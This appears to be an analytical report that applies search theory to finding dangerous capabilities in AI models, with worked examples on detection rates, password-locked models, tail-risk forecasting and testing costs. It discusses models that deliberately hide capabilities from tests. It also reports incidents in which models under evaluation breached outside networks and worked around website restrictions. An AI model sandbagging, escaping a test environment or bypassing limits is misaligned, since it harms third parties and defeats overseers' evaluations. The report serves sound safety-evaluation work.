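Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Its two flight recorders carried beacons that were supposed to emit an acoustic signal on contact with water. Two ships listened for 31 days, until the batteries were probably flat, and heard nothing. Sonar searches of the seabed in August 2009 and in the spring of 2010 also failed. In July 2010 the French accident investigators asked a group of search analysts to work out where the wreck was likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the group's work.

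The analysts began with a circle of 40 nautical miles around the aircraft's last known position. They combined three probability maps of the circle: one that treated every point as equally likely, one that used data on nine earlier accidents, and one that traced the drift of recovered bodies backwards. Then they lowered the probability of each location according to how well the failed searches had covered it.

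For the beacon search, the analysts estimated that the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres. Records of earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. The chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons was therefore 92% if they survived or failed independently, and 72% if they survived or failed together. The analysts used a weighted average of 77%. For each search track that passed within 1,730 metres of a location, they multiplied the location's weight by 0.23, the chance of hearing nothing.

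The ships had thoroughly covered the area where the wreck lay, so this calculation made the right area look unlikely. But the analysts doubted the beacons and drew a second map assuming neither had worked. The wreck was in a high-probability part of that map. The 2011 search started near the centre of the circle and found the wreck after a week. A recovered beacon made no signal when investigators later connected it to a fully charged battery.

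The analysts had allowed for broken beacons, but they treated each silent pass as independent evidence. In the case where both beacons survive or both fail, the chance that they are dead starts at 20%. If the wreck is near the track, one silent pass raises it to 71%. A second silent pass then adds little, because a dead beacon stays dead. Together the two passes should reduce the location's weight to 21% of its original value. Multiplying by the same factor for each pass reduces it to 8%, because this wrongly assumes that the beacons have a new chance of having survived the crash on each pass.

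Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, says that the analysts should have computed one joint distribution over the location of the wreck and the state of the beacons. Hearing no signal would then have changed both probabilities, giving the investigators a single map and a probability that the beacons had failed. The two-rate example above is such a joint distribution, over whether the capability is present and whether the methods are any good.

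The analysts were more cautious about the surface search in the first six days after the crash. They thought an effective search would probably have found debris sooner, but this one found none until the sixth day, so they put a 70% chance on it having been ineffective for reasons they did not know. When a model fails a task it ought to find easy, evaluators could likewise assign a probability to their elicitation having been ineffective.

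The analysts had better evidence for the sonar searches. The sonar had picked up oil drums and other small objects on the seabed. None of these was the wreck, but finding them confirmed that the sonar was working, and the analysts were comfortable with a detection probability of 90%.

### Planting something to find

Kishi and Tatsuno proposed that, before the search, the searcher scatter "dummies" that give the same signal as the real object. Each time the sensor detects a dummy, the searcher counts it and returns it to a random position. For a given length of search, the more dummy detections the searcher has counted, the less likely it is that the real object is present.

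In the two-rate example, suppose the testers plant one dummy capability that is exactly as hard to find as the real one would be, and after two months they still haven't found the real one.

| Result for the dummy | Probability that the real capability is present |
|---|---|
| No dummy planted | 4.5% |
| Planted and never found | 8.1% |
| Planted and found three times | 0.3% |

Although the work on the real model was the same in all three cases, a developer who had to decide now would clear it in the first and third and restrict it in the second.

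Tatsuno and Kisi calculated how much time dummies save. In one set of examples, the object has a 50% chance of being in the area, and the sensor's detection rate averages 2 per unit of time but is highly uncertain. The searcher wants to reach a specified probability of finding the object if it is there.

| Required chance of finding the object, if present | Expected search time without dummies | Expected search time with dummies |
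|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 13.26 | 4.27 |
| 98.6% | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| 97.2% | 2.92 | 2.19 |
| 87.1% | 1.22 | 1.16 |

Dummies cut the search time by two-thirds in the top row and by about 5% in the bottom one. Without them, near-certain detection takes so long because the searcher has to keep going in case the sensor is poor. If the sensor is good, the searcher learns this early from the dummies. They help less when the searcher already knows the sensor well, and Kishi and Tatsuno found that adding more of them helps only slightly. The times also exclude the work of putting dummies back, which Kishi and Tatsuno admit would take time and labour in practice. They recommend dummies when the sensor is uncertain and the object so valuable that "overlooking is by no means permitted", a description that fits a dangerous capability rather well.

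Kaur's positive control is the same thing as a dummy. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) show how to make one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned language models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by further fine-tuning without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

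Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good examples to train on. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one recognizable group of problems also unlocked performance on others, and could even unlock abilities hidden behind a different password.

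Demonstrations that were often wrong worked less well, leaving performance below the model's real level however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones, recovered most of the hidden performance, provided that the poor demonstrations were good enough to start from. On one task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference answers left a large gap. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds what human demonstrators can do, a case safety evaluators particularly care about.

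A method that can't unlock a password-locked model is poor, at least for that task. Success is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how closely a password lock resembles the ways capabilities are hidden naturally. A dummy used to test a search at sea likewise has to give the same signal as the real object. Greenblatt and colleagues used artificial locks because they knew of only a few natural elicitation failures. They partly addressed the worry by also locking models during original training, and the results were broadly similar.

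Password locks also represent only one reason a model might fail a test. They don't measure what a model could gain from tools, a better scaffold, or a very large fine-tuning run that teaches it something new. A team could be excellent at unlocking password-locked models and still never think of building the Naptime scaffold.

A dummy that is easier to find than the real capability can leave testers worse off than if they had used no dummy. Suppose the testers find the dummy three times in two months and conclude that the probability of danger is 0.3%. If their detection rate for the real capability is 0.1 per month, the probability should be 8.3%.

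### Detection rates at different levels of danger

Capabilities come in degrees, unlike wrecks and planted objects, which are either found or not. A model that can exploit a flaw in a small website is less dangerous than one that can shut down a power grid. Bova and colleagues place these capabilities on a single scale of danger and let the detection rate vary along it.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether a model has passed a danger level y*, and the model's true level is y. Tests for anything above y fail because the model can't do it. Tests for levels below y* may succeed, but they don't show that the model has crossed the line. Only tests between the two levels can reveal the crossing. If r(u) is the detection rate of the tests at level u, the probability of missing it is

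C = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

This has the same form as e^(−at), with distance past the danger level in place of time.

Bova and colleagues work through hypothetical cases on a scale from 0 to 10, with the danger level at 5. With a detection rate of 0.5 at every level, the tests have an 8% chance of missing a model at level 10. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because there was no money to design harder tests, the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. It rises past 80% if the danger level is also moved up into the range where the tests are weak. A high detection rate below level 6 doesn't help then, because those tests can't show that a model has crossed the danger level.

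The formula also implies that a model just past the line is the hardest to catch. At a rate of 0.5, the tests miss 61% of models at level 6, because only a narrow band of tests can detect them. The same suite may therefore justify clearing a model of one danger but not another. In the $1 billion example, a clean result can reverse a decision to restrict only if the sensitivity is at least 52.6%. The tests that weaken above level 6 have a sensitivity of about 59% for a model at level 10, which is just enough. For a model at level 6, their sensitivity is 39%, so the developer should restrict even after a clean result.

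r(u) is hard to measure. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by two testing organizations, Apollo Research and METR, and found it hard to derive detection rates from the reported results, which were mostly success rates on groups of tasks. A success rate measures how well the model performed, and working out from it how reliably the tests detect a capability requires knowing what the model could really do.

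### Where the comparison with search breaks down

A single scale of danger is a simplification, because a model may have several dangerous capabilities or none, and finding one doesn't end the search for others. *A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) studies a version of this problem in which someone fishes a lake with an unknown number of fish of different sizes, and applies it to finding bugs in software. If the number of fish follows a Poisson distribution with a known average, the best plan is to fish for a fixed time, regardless of the catch. If the average is also uncertain, each catch raises the expected number of remaining fish, because it suggests that the lake is well stocked. Testers who quickly find several dangerous capabilities should therefore expect more and keep looking.

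Some models of this kind assume that larger targets are easier to find. Ferguson notes that this assumption is natural for oil deposits, but it would be risky for AI capabilities. Bova and colleagues expect detection rates to fall at higher levels of danger, partly because harder tests take longer to build.

Elicitation techniques also overlap, unlike searches of separate squares of the seabed. Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, unlocked some abilities by training on others. This overlap can make elicitation more efficient than a search at sea, but it also makes failures less informative. If two techniques succeed on exactly the same models, trying the second after the first has failed adds no information. Bova and colleagues treat overlapping tests as one composite test, but someone still has to estimate how powerful the composite is.

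The comparison fails most seriously when a model underperforms on purpose. A wreck doesn't move out of the way when it hears the sonar. Tatsuno and Kisi assume that the expected time to find an object, if it is there, is finite. That fails if there is any chance that the object can never be found. Suppose a fraction q of capable models would hide the capability from every test the developer can run. Then however long the tests continue, p(t) never falls below

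pq / (1 − p + pq).

At p = 10% and q = 20%, the floor is 2.2%. The developer would still clear the model, with an expected loss of about $22 million that more testing of the same kind could not reduce. At q = 50%, the floor is 5.3%, which is above the clearing threshold, so the tests are worth nothing. A developer who looked only at p(t)·a(t) could easily misread this result, because the product falls towards zero as the tests fail to find the capability. The product falls because the tests have stopped working, while the probability of danger has hardly changed.

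*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can never put an upper limit on the ability of an uncooperative model, and that a different evaluator can change this but harder elicitation can't. The paper also predicts that adding random noise to the weights of a model that is concealing an ability will make it answer as it would without concealment, which suggests another way to search for hidden abilities. The effect should be weaker on tasks that need more layers of processing.

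## How much more effort a larger loss justifies

A larger loss justifies a longer search, but how much longer depends mostly on how well the developer knows its detection rate. If it knows the rate, a loss ten times larger justifies about two more months of elicitation in the running example. If it doesn't, the same increase can justify two more years. And if its methods might never expose the capability, no amount of testing with them can justify clearing the model once the loss is large enough. These results come from increasing L in the stopping rule from search theory, p(t)·a(t)·(L − B) > c, while keeping the example's other figures the same.

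### A known detection rate

At a detection rate of 1 per month, every 2.3 months of work cuts the chance of missing a capability that is present by a factor of ten. So if L rises tenfold, another 2.3 months of failure bring the expected damage from a miss back to where it was. Solving the stopping rule for t gives

t = (1/a) · [ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(a(L − B)/c − 1)].

The developer should stop after 7.0 months if the loss is $1 billion, 9.3 months if it is $10 billion, and 11.6 months if it is $100 billion. Effort grows with the logarithm of L, so each tenfold rise in L adds about 2.3/a months. If a is 0.1 per month, each tenfold rise adds about 23 months.

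The extra work costs little compared with the potential loss. As the loss rises from $1 billion to $100 billion, the expected cost of the whole plan rises only from $5.7 million to $6.1 million. The longer search offsets the larger loss almost exactly, so the expected damage from misses stays at about $90,000.

The developer therefore doesn't need a precise figure for L. Overestimating it by a factor of ten wastes 2.3 months and $230,000. The detection rate matters much more. At 2 per month instead of 1, the search takes 3.8 months for a $1 billion loss and 5.0 months for a $10 billion loss. A developer whose better methods achieve a rate of 2 thus finishes the $10 billion search before one with a rate of 1 finishes the $1 billion search.

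### An uncertain detection rate

In their numerical examples, Tatsuno and Kisi model an uncertain detection rate with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over the positive numbers. Near zero, its density is proportional to a^(k−1), where a is the detection rate and k is the shape parameter. A smaller k puts more weight on rates near zero, which means a greater chance that the methods are very poor.

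Take a shape of 2 and a mean of 1 per month. This is not an especially gloomy assumption, since it implies only a 1.8% chance that the rate is below 0.1. Averaged over the distribution, the chance that t months of work miss a capability that is present is

(β/(β + t))^k, where β is the shape divided by the mean, here 2.

After six months that is 6.25%, compared with 0.25% for a developer who knows the rate is 1. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, notes the same effect in repeated attempts at a question, where using only the mean of varying success rates can overstate the chance of at least one success.

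As in the two-rate example, the expected detection rate falls as the search fails. If the capability is there, it is k/(β + t) after t months, or about 0.1 after 18. For a long search, the product in the stopping rule is therefore approximately

p(t) · a(t) ≈ [p/(1 − p)] · kβ^k / (β + t)^(k+1).

Setting this equal to c/(L − B) shows that β + t is proportional to (L − B)^(1/(k + 1)). When the shape k is 2, this is a cube root, so a tenfold rise in the loss roughly doubles the search.

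Getting p(t) below the clearing threshold is a different target because it doesn't depend on a(t). The probability p(t) falls as (β + t)^(−k) and the threshold falls as 1/L, so the time needed grows roughly as L^(1/k), which is the square root of L here because k = 2.

| Loss from a miss | Clearing threshold | Known rate: months to reach threshold | Known rate: months to stop | Uncertain rate: months to reach threshold | Uncertain rate: months to stop |
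|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | 0.7 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 18 |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 3.1 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 43 |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | 5.4 | 11.6 | 28 | 94 |
| $1 trillion | 0.005% | 7.7 | 13.9 | 92 | 205 |

If both developers had to decide after six months, the one who knows its rate could clear the model as long as the loss from missing a dangerous capability were no more than about $180 billion. The one with the uncertain rate could clear it only if that loss were no more than about $7 billion, and would otherwise have to restrict it.

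As the loss grows, the time needed to reach the threshold increases faster than the time at which searching stops being worthwhile, so a large enough loss makes the search pointless. With the uncertain rate, once the loss exceeds about $4 trillion, even the best search plan costs more than the $50 million it takes to restrict the model immediately.

How much weight to put on very low rates is partly an empirical question. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined data on repeated attempts to solve 128 mathematics problems and to get models to comply with 159 harmful prompts. On any single problem or prompt, failure became exponentially less likely with more attempts, as it does when the detection rate is known. But the average failure rate across all of them usually fell only as a power law, because a few had success rates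 close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law's exponent depends on the density of success rates near zero, which the shape parameter controls in the gamma distribution.

One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow the power law. It complied with every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average down. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports shapes that were often below 1 for attacks on safeguards, which would make the required effort rise even faster with L than in the table.

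These distributions cover many problems, but the developer is uncertain about one capability. The evidence applies to that capability only if it is a typical member of some group the developer has already measured.

### Methods that may never work

Under a gamma distribution, every capability has a positive detection rate, so a developer who kept testing would eventually find it. If instead a fraction q of capable models would pass every available test, p(t) can't fall below the floor given earlier, pq/(1 − p + pq).

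With q = 10%, the floor is 1.1%. This is below the 5% threshold for a $1 billion loss, so the developer can test for a while and then clear the model. For a $10 billion loss, the threshold is 0.5%, which the developer can never reach. The threshold falls below the floor once the loss exceeds about $4.6 billion.

More generally, the floor is below the clearing threshold only if

q < [(1 − p)/p] · B/(L − B).

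The largest tolerable q is 47% for a $1 billion loss, 4.5% for $10 billion and 0.45% for $100 billion. This limit is almost inversely proportional to the loss, and more months of the same work do not reduce q itself.

If the loss is $1 billion and q = 10%, the developer should stop after 6.8 months, slightly earlier than it would without the blind spot. But the expected damage from misses rises from $90,000 to about $10 million.

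A developer whose old methods can't bring p below the threshold can restrict the model or look for new methods. With $10 billion at stake and p at 1.1%, another year of using the old methods is worth nothing. A new method that would expose 80% of the capabilities the old ones can't reach is worth about $28 million, and it would have to expose at least 55% of them to be worth anything.

### What a run of failures can rule out

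Testers who don't want to assume a prior or a detection rate can still put a limit on how often a method succeeds. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n patients without it, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, if n is above 30.

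The 3 comes from finding the success rate r at which n failures in a row would be only 5% likely. Solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 gives r close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, its success rate on that task with that method is probably below 1%.

A success rate of 1% may not be low enough, because an attacker who can make 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit on the attacker's chance down to 5%, the testers would need about 60 times as many attempts as the attacker. To keep this limit multiplied by L constant, they would have to increase the number of attempts in proportion to L, which is far steeper than the logarithm above. The bound requires so many attempts because it doesn't take into account any prior belief that the capability is absent.

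A 95% upper limit on the success rate can also mislead a developer who uses it as a probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% limits may lead to poor decisions when used in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty. Suppose a developer has tested an implausible capability 30 times and a plausible one 300 times, without success. The limits are 10% and 1%, so a developer who ranked the dangers by them would spend the next month on the implausible one.

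Repeating one method bounds only that method's success rate, as GPT-4 Turbo's results with the Naptime scaffold illustrate. A bound on the share of all methods that work depends on how many different methods testers try. If testers picked ten at random from all those an attacker might use, and every one failed, up to 26% of the attacker's methods could still work (at 95% confidence), however often the testers repeated each. (This is the exact figure, since 3/n is only a rough guide when n is this small.) In practice, testers use the methods they know instead of picking at random, so even this bound may not hold.

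The same arithmetic applies to q. A developer could estimate q by planting capabilities in reference models and counting how many its methods miss. For a $10 billion loss, q must be below 4.5%, and showing this with 95% confidence would mean finding about 65 planted capabilities without missing any. For a $100 billion loss, the developer would have to find more than 660 without missing any, and all of them would have to be hidden in ways that resemble how real dangerous capabilities are hidden.

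### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Recording only whether a prompt succeeded or failed leaves out how likely it was to succeed. A prompt that fails every time might have had a one in a thousand chance of working, or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict model failures that testing has not yet produced.

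For each query, Jones and colleagues calculate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour in question. They can often get this from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, without generating thousands of responses. They then convert each probability P into a score, −log(−log P). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

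In the main test, the queries asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used four Anthropic models, making forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checking them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were that close.

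The average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

A tenfold error is tolerable only when the forecast is far from the clearing threshold. The forecasts also assume that evaluation queries come from the same distribution as later queries. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a widely used model may receive billions of queries a day.

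Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the method fails consistently. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They show that this can happen when deployment includes a kind of input too rare to appear in the evaluation set, because the fitted line then describes only the ordinary inputs. If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common ones can do better.

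Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. Fine-tuning this way could make a model's failures easier to plan for, but it requires training data that already contain the rare inputs.

Other researchers make rare events more common during testing and then correct their estimates for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more likely, sampling from the altered model, and reweighting the results to estimate how often the original model produces such outputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. They find the prompts that produce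 the most severe behaviour, search similar prompts for worse behaviour, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. For example, three steps with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of one in a thousand.

Eshra and colleagues' method needed as few as 200 evaluations, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. But it was tested on excessively long and repetitive answers, not dangerous capabilities. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built with another language model, and using a different model to build it gave different probabilities. They therefore advise against reading the results as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

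OpenAI starts from real use instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last response, having the new model write another, and counting the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, and finalised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at real usage.

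Even if a single model produced no instance of some behaviour in 1.3 million conversations, the 3/n limit would still allow about 2,300 instances per billion conversations. The limit doubles if the auditor notices only half of the instances. Past conversations also contain little evidence about an attacker who builds a new scaffold after release.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predict how many problems a model will solve given many attempts at each. They fit a distribution to the success rates and use most of their samples on the hardest problems, which influence the result most. Their predictions matched the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem more closely than those of earlier methods did. But they assume that every problem has a fixed success rate above zero, which rules out problems the model can never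 solve. They also exclude methods that use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones, which a determined attacker would probably use.

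## What another round of elicitation costs

This report has so far put the cost of a month of elicitation, c, at $100,000, which covers everything the developer gives up by testing for longer. In practice, c has at least five parts: the computing power to run the model, the time of experts and engineers, fine-tuning, the delay to the release, and the risk that a test itself causes damage. Computing power has the best published figures and is usually the smallest part.

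A price per month means little without the detection rate. Dividing the stopping rule by a(t) gives

p(t) · (L − B) > c/a,

where c/a is the expected cost of finding the capability if it is there. In the running example this is $100,000, because at a rate of 1 per month the search takes a month on average. Spending more per month only makes sense if it raises a at least in proportion.

### Computing power

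AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives prices for long attempts at hacking tasks. An attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. In its own parallel tests, the security firm Irregular paid under $1 an attempt for easy challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few. At $10 an attempt, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $10,000.

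Writing the tasks can be cheap too. *SecProbe* (2026) describes AI agents that build a cybersecurity task for about 64 cents in model fees. Its budget was about $5,000, or 79 cents an attempt, for running 353 tasks once on nine models, each in two agent set-ups.

Harder tasks cost more. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. At $10 per 50 million tokens, an attempt that uses a billion tokens costs $200. A thousand such attempts would use up two months of the example's budget.

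### What a bigger budget buys

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured what security agents gain from extra spending. The attack tasks were 39 challenges from Cybench, in which an agent has to find a hidden string by breaking into a practice system or decoding something. The defence tasks were 31 questions about recorded attacks on a fictional company. Each attempt could cost up to $2.10. The researchers then replayed the records and counted only the successes that had cost $0.80 or less.

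| Model | Attack tasks: $0.80 cap, then full budget | Defence points: $0.80 cap, then full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6%, 74.4% | 91.3%, 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1%, 86.3% | 73.0%, 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5%, 94.0% | 74.1%, 81.0% |

On the attack tasks, the extra $1.30 raised one model's score by 18.8 percentage points and another's by 2.6. On defence, a separate run of DeepSeek v4 Flash with the limit doubled to $4.20 scored 73.9%, which is within the noise of its score at the original limit. Kassianik and colleagues explain that extra budget on an attack task lets the agent explore and recover from false starts. On a defence task, it often pays for more searches after the agent has overlooked the crucial evidence.

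Some of the lowest scores were unrelated to the budget. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack task, so its run of 117 attempts cost $1.64 and gave no information about its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, then 87.2% in a later run after the researchers' account passed OpenAI's verification. The researchers don't attribute the whole increase to verification, since other things may have changed between the runs. Still, a tester facing a model that refuses should spend any additional money on getting access to a version that doesn't.

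Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that government institutes gained little from larger token budgets when they tested two openly released models on Cybench and Intercode, an easier set of hacking challenges. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and returns were already diminishing before 1 million. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had mostly been repeating itself, and more tokens only prolonged the repetition. Failed attempts also took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones, so testing takes longer when a model mostly fails.

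Some failures came from the tests themselves. The testers searched for signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files and timeouts, and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named the wrong file. Fixing such faults might raise the detection rate more cheaply than buying tokens would.

Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may make better use of large budgets, and AISI has since found that newer models do. Returns also vary by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that nearly doubling the usual budget added 0.3 percentage points on a software engineering benchmark, while a tenfold increase added 11.7 on difficult mathematics. The sensible first step is therefore a small trial at several budgets, which shows whether the success rate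 is still rising.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is a good measure of whether an attack would be economical, but a poor stopping rule for a developer who wants to rule out a capability, because a single late and expensive success can be worth L − B.

### People and fine-tuning

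Kassianik and colleagues' totals leave out infrastructure and the time analysts spend reviewing results, and public figures for staff costs are scarce. One indication of scale is Fortune's (2026) report that Anthropic responded to this year's security incidents by moving about 150 product engineers to security work from April. If each costs $30,000 a month (an invented figure), the total is $4.5 million a month, and Anthropic also loses whatever they would otherwise have built. They were securing systems in general, so only part of this would count as elicitation, but even five engineers at that rate would cost more than the example's entire monthly budget.

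The cost of fine-tuning depends largely on the training examples. The password-locked models needed between one and a few hundred demonstrations. If an expert spends two hours on each demonstration and charges $200 an hour, one demonstration costs $400 and 300 demonstrations cost $120,000.

A developer pays for a training set or a new scaffold before learning anything from it. The moment-by-moment stopping rule doesn't suit such upfront costs, so the developer should compare the price of the whole method with its expected value of sample information (EVSI).

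### Waiting

While testers work, the developer usually can't sell the finished model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $3 billion a month. If holding back one release left a thousandth of that compute and infrastructure idle, the delay would cost over $3 million a month, not counting lost sales. Delay is often the largest part of c because its cost depends on the size of the developer's business, while the testers' bill depends on the size of the testing team.

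The table adds a monthly cost of delay to the example's $100,000 and assumes that nothing is released until testing ends.

| Cost of delay per month | When to stop | Expected loss of the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 months | $5.7 million |
| $1 million | 4.6 months | $10.6 million |
| $5 million | 3.0 months | $24.0 million |
| $15 million | 1.9 months | $46.3 million |
| $20 million | Restrict without testing | $50 million |

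B should include only costs the developer can still avoid by clearing the model. Time already spent on testing is lost either way, so that delay doesn't belong in B, even though it also reduces sales. Suppose three months of tests have cost $15 million in delay and left the probability of danger at 6%. Clearing the model has an expected loss of $60 million and restricting it costs $50 million, so the developer should restrict it. Adding the $15 million to B would raise the clearing threshold from 5% to 6.5%, and the developer would clear the model by mistake. B should include the time needed to build safeguards, because the developer has to wait for them only if it restricts the model.

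An expensive delay is also a reason to hire more testers. If delay costs $5 million a month and ten teams work at once without duplicating one another, each team-month of testing adds only $500,000 in delay costs. The best plan then takes about two weeks, and its expected loss falls from $24.0 million to $8.4 million. In practice, though, teams duplicate some work, and adding testers doesn't shorten laboratory studies or training runs.

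Developers can shorten the wait in other ways. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first, which brings in some revenue and feedback while testing continues. (The public also loses something when a useful model is late, which a developer's own figure for c may leave out.)

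### Tests that do harm

A test of hacking ability can end in a real attack. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic audited 141,006 evaluation runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' networks. Anthropic began the audit after an OpenAI model under evaluation attacked Hugging Face's systems. In November, Epoch AI reported that agents in a third-party evaluation had targeted Epoch's website in October but had not reached private data.

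Three organizations were breached in 141,006 runs, or about one for every 47,000 runs. If each breach did $1 million of damage (again an invented figure), the expected harm would be $21 a run, about twice what AISI paid for computing power. But this average is a misleading estimate of the harm to expect from the next run. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the four incidents Anthropic eventually found all occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner, where a faulty set-up had left the models connected to the internet. The risk therefore depends mainly on the test environment, and even the first run in an unchecked environment may be far more dangerous than a later run in a sound one.

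Harm is also likelier when the model has the capability. If h is the expected damage per month of testing a capable model, the developer should continue while

p(t) · [a(L − B) − h] > c.

If h is $1 million, testing at p = 10% adds an expected harm of $100,000 a month, which doubles the cost. Once p has fallen to 0.01%, the expected harm is $100 a month. The danger from testing therefore mostly affects whether and how to begin, and hardly changes when to stop.

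Thorough elicitation can raise h along with a. The Claude models in the summer's incidents were running without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, because testers want to know what a model can do when nothing blocks it. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it began reviewing transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks suspected escapes during tests, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites.

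Cutting off the internet lowers h, but it may lower a too, because a real attacker would be online. In the joint exercise, an automated scan found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks and in very few of the easy ones. If working offline reduces the detection rate from 1 to 0.8 per month, the expected loss in the running example rises by about $160,000, so disconnecting is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than that. If delay costs $5 million a month, the expected loss rises by about $3.5 million, and the developer might do better to build a realistic copy of the internet for its tests.

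### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest for newly reached levels of performance, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They caution against reading the numbers as exact.

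In the formula for the stopping time, c appears inside a logarithm, so dividing it by 13 adds ln 13, or about 2.6, to the term in brackets and lengthens the search by 2.6/a. In the running example, the developer stops after 9.5 months instead of 7.0, but the expected cost of testing still drops from about $640,000 to $67,000. At a detection rate of 0.1 per month, the same fall in price justifies searching for 26 more months.

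Other estimates of the fall in prices are smaller. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at five- to tenfold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices halved in a year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. Zhu also tracks the same models from month to month and finds that their prices fall by only about 10% a year.

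| Measure | Annual fall in price | Extra effort justified at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 2.6 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6 to 2.3 months |
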